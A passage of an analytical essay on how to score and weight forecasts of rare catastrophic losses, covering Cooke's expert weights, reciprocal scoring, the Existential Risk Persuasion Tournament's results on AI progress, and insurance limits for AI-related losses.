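The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance. Unlike with the other scores, higher is better. If the true answers to ten questions fall 1, 4, 5 and 0 times in an expert's four ranges, the expert scores 0.68. An overconfident expert with counts of 2, 3, 3 and 2 scores 0.10. The model multiplies this score by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, so if the two experts gave equally narrow ranges, the first would get almost seven times the weight of the second.

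The evidence for such weights is fairly good. In an early comparison, Cooke's weights scored higher than equal weights in 44 of 45 studies. However, as *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out, the comparison used the same questions and formula that had produced the weights. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) removed the first of these flaws by setting the weights on 80% of each study's questions and testing them on the rest. They used 49 later studies, with 530 experts and 580 seed questions, and the weighted combination beat equal weights in 42 of them.

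The gain came from narrower ranges. Average calibration was slightly worse, at 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weights. The test still used Cooke's own formula, and critics object that its calibration score is not proper. A separate comparison of point forecasts avoids this problem. The medians of the performance-weighted combinations were 65% closer to the truth than the average of the experts' medians, while the medians of the equally weighted combinations were 46% closer. Much of the improvement therefore came from combining whole distributions, which doesn't require identifying the best experts.

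The answers to seed questions about AI would probably share a cause, such as the speed of AI progress. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, examined three social-science studies with related seed questions and estimated that 18 to 21 questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If every pair of questions has an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, no number of questions can carry more information than about 15 independent ones. In Calleo's simulations, the usual test, which should reject 5% of perfectly calibrated experts, rejected up to 68% of them.

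Even if the questions are independent, there may be too few of them. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration takes 1,546 judgements. The weights may still be useful for screening out very poor experts. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied the weights to panels of language models and found their advantage clearest when some of the models were unreliable.

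The three quantiles are a more basic limitation for tail risks, because all of them are zero for the firm under every forecast. An organiser could instead ask how large a loss would be if it exceeded $10 million. The 95% quantiles would then differ between the forecasts, but they still would not show how large the top 5% of losses might be.

### Predicting other forecasters

Reciprocal scoring doesn't need an outcome. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose dividing good forecasters into separate groups and grading each person by the distance between their forecast and another group's median. If the other group is likely to research the question carefully, the best way to predict its median is to research the question too.

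Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing may all settle on a lazy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, who win a prize only if they agree. They could all say zero without any research, and none of them would gain by changing the answer. But if one of them is known to work hard whatever the others do, the others can win only by working hard too. The method can also fail if friends in different groups coordinate, or if a forecaster ignores evidence that the other group is unlikely to have.

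Karger and colleagues tested the method on ten questions that would be settled within a month, on topics such as the weather, share prices and Covid-19 cases. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to be graded on outcomes, graded on how close their forecasts came to those of a superforecaster panel, or not graded. The table gives the median participant's error in standard deviations, measured from the ungraded group's mean (lower is better).

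| Group | Participants | Error of median forecasts | Error of all five percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ungraded | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Graded on outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On median forecasts, reciprocal scoring did as well as grading on outcomes (p = 0.40). It did slightly worse when forecasts were scored on all five percentiles (p = 0.03), but that measure added up the squared distance of each percentile from the outcome. A forecaster minimises the expected sum by setting all five percentiles equal to the mean, so the measure favours forecasts that are too narrow. The experiment shows that reciprocal scoring can motivate people to make careful short-term forecasts, but it gives almost no evidence about tails.

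For rare catastrophes, the main worry is that the groups share a bias. Someone who believes the risk is 10% but expects the other group to say 1% does best to report 1%. Karger and colleagues propose choosing forecasters with strong track records, whose views should be close to the truth. That works only if skill on checkable questions carries over to questions that nobody can check.

### A tournament on extinction

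In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters made forecasts about threats to humanity and answered many questions that would be settled sooner. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. Participants who were better at predicting other people's views gave lower risk estimates, which may reflect better judgement or views closer to the majority's. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views.

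The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports results for the 38 of the 172 questions that had answers by 2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups were more accurate than members of the public, but not more accurate than simple rules that predicted no change or extended the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions asked about unlikely events, which did not happen. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts.

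Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what actually happened on four questions.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

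The experts scored much better than the superforecasters on these questions, with an average log score of 1.55 against 2.60 (lower is better). This is weak evidence for the experts' higher estimates of AI risk, because all four outcomes depended on how quickly AI improved and so provide much less evidence than four independent questions would. Across all the questions settled so far, the correlations between accuracy and views on long-run risks were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Short-run accuracy therefore gives an organiser little help in choosing whose forecasts of catastrophe should count.

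The estimates may also depend on how the question is worded. A reader of the announcement pointed out that when the researchers asked the public about extinction in odds instead of percentages, the estimates were a million times lower. A staff member replied that the effect was probably smaller for tournament participants. Even a much smaller effect could exceed the gap between 1% and 6%, and no outcome will show which wording produced the better estimate.

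### Forecasts, limits and tests

Even a modest scoring scheme would expose a forecaster who predicted a tail as light as γ = 1/3, and people who expect to be scored have reason to state a number and explain it. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum reports research in which vague phrases and coarse scales made geopolitical forecasts less accurate, and precise numbers helped most with very rare events such as mass atrocities. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue that better forecasts could save a very large number of lives even if they improve planning only one to five years ahead. These are good reasons to score forecasts of incidents and moderate losses, but they don't make a 1% forecast of extinction any easier to check.

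Nassim Taleb would focus on decisions rather than on scoring forecasts. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), he argues that people can often be sure what to do in a situation they understand poorly, and that decisions should aim at survival. For losses, that often means limiting exposure. For example, an insurer might cover the firm's annual loss up to $20 million.

| Expected cost per year | Lighter | True | Heavier |
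|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer, without a limit | $300,000 | $600,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Insurer, with a $20 million limit | $275,000 | $317,000 | $327,000 |
| Left with the firm under the limit | $25,000 | $283,000 | $673,000 |

With the limit, the insurer can set a reasonable price without knowing which forecast is right. That makes limits more dependable than any score for whoever can impose them. However, the firm now bears nearly all the uncertainty about the tail, and if it can't pay, its creditors or the people it harmed bear the loss. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses from failures at upstream AI providers, and suggest catastrophe bonds, a mutual insurer for AI developers and government support for the largest risks. Whoever provides that money still has to judge how much to set aside. Limits can also apply to the technology itself, by restricting what an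 AI system can access or spend. These limits reduce the loss instead of moving it to someone else.

The third position is that AI changes too fast for past losses to guide prices. If the length of tasks agents can complete kept doubling every four months, it would grow about 33,000-fold over the five years of the scheme, and few people would use the first year's claims to price insurance for the last year's agents. Trout and colleagues argue this persuasively, and also warn that an insurer's private claims data will quickly lose its value. But their argument applies to forecasts based only on loss history. A forecaster can use this month's performance tests to predict next year's incidents, and a proper score can grade that forecast as well as any other. Fast change makes it more important to repeat the forecasts often and to check whether good test results are followed by fewer losses.
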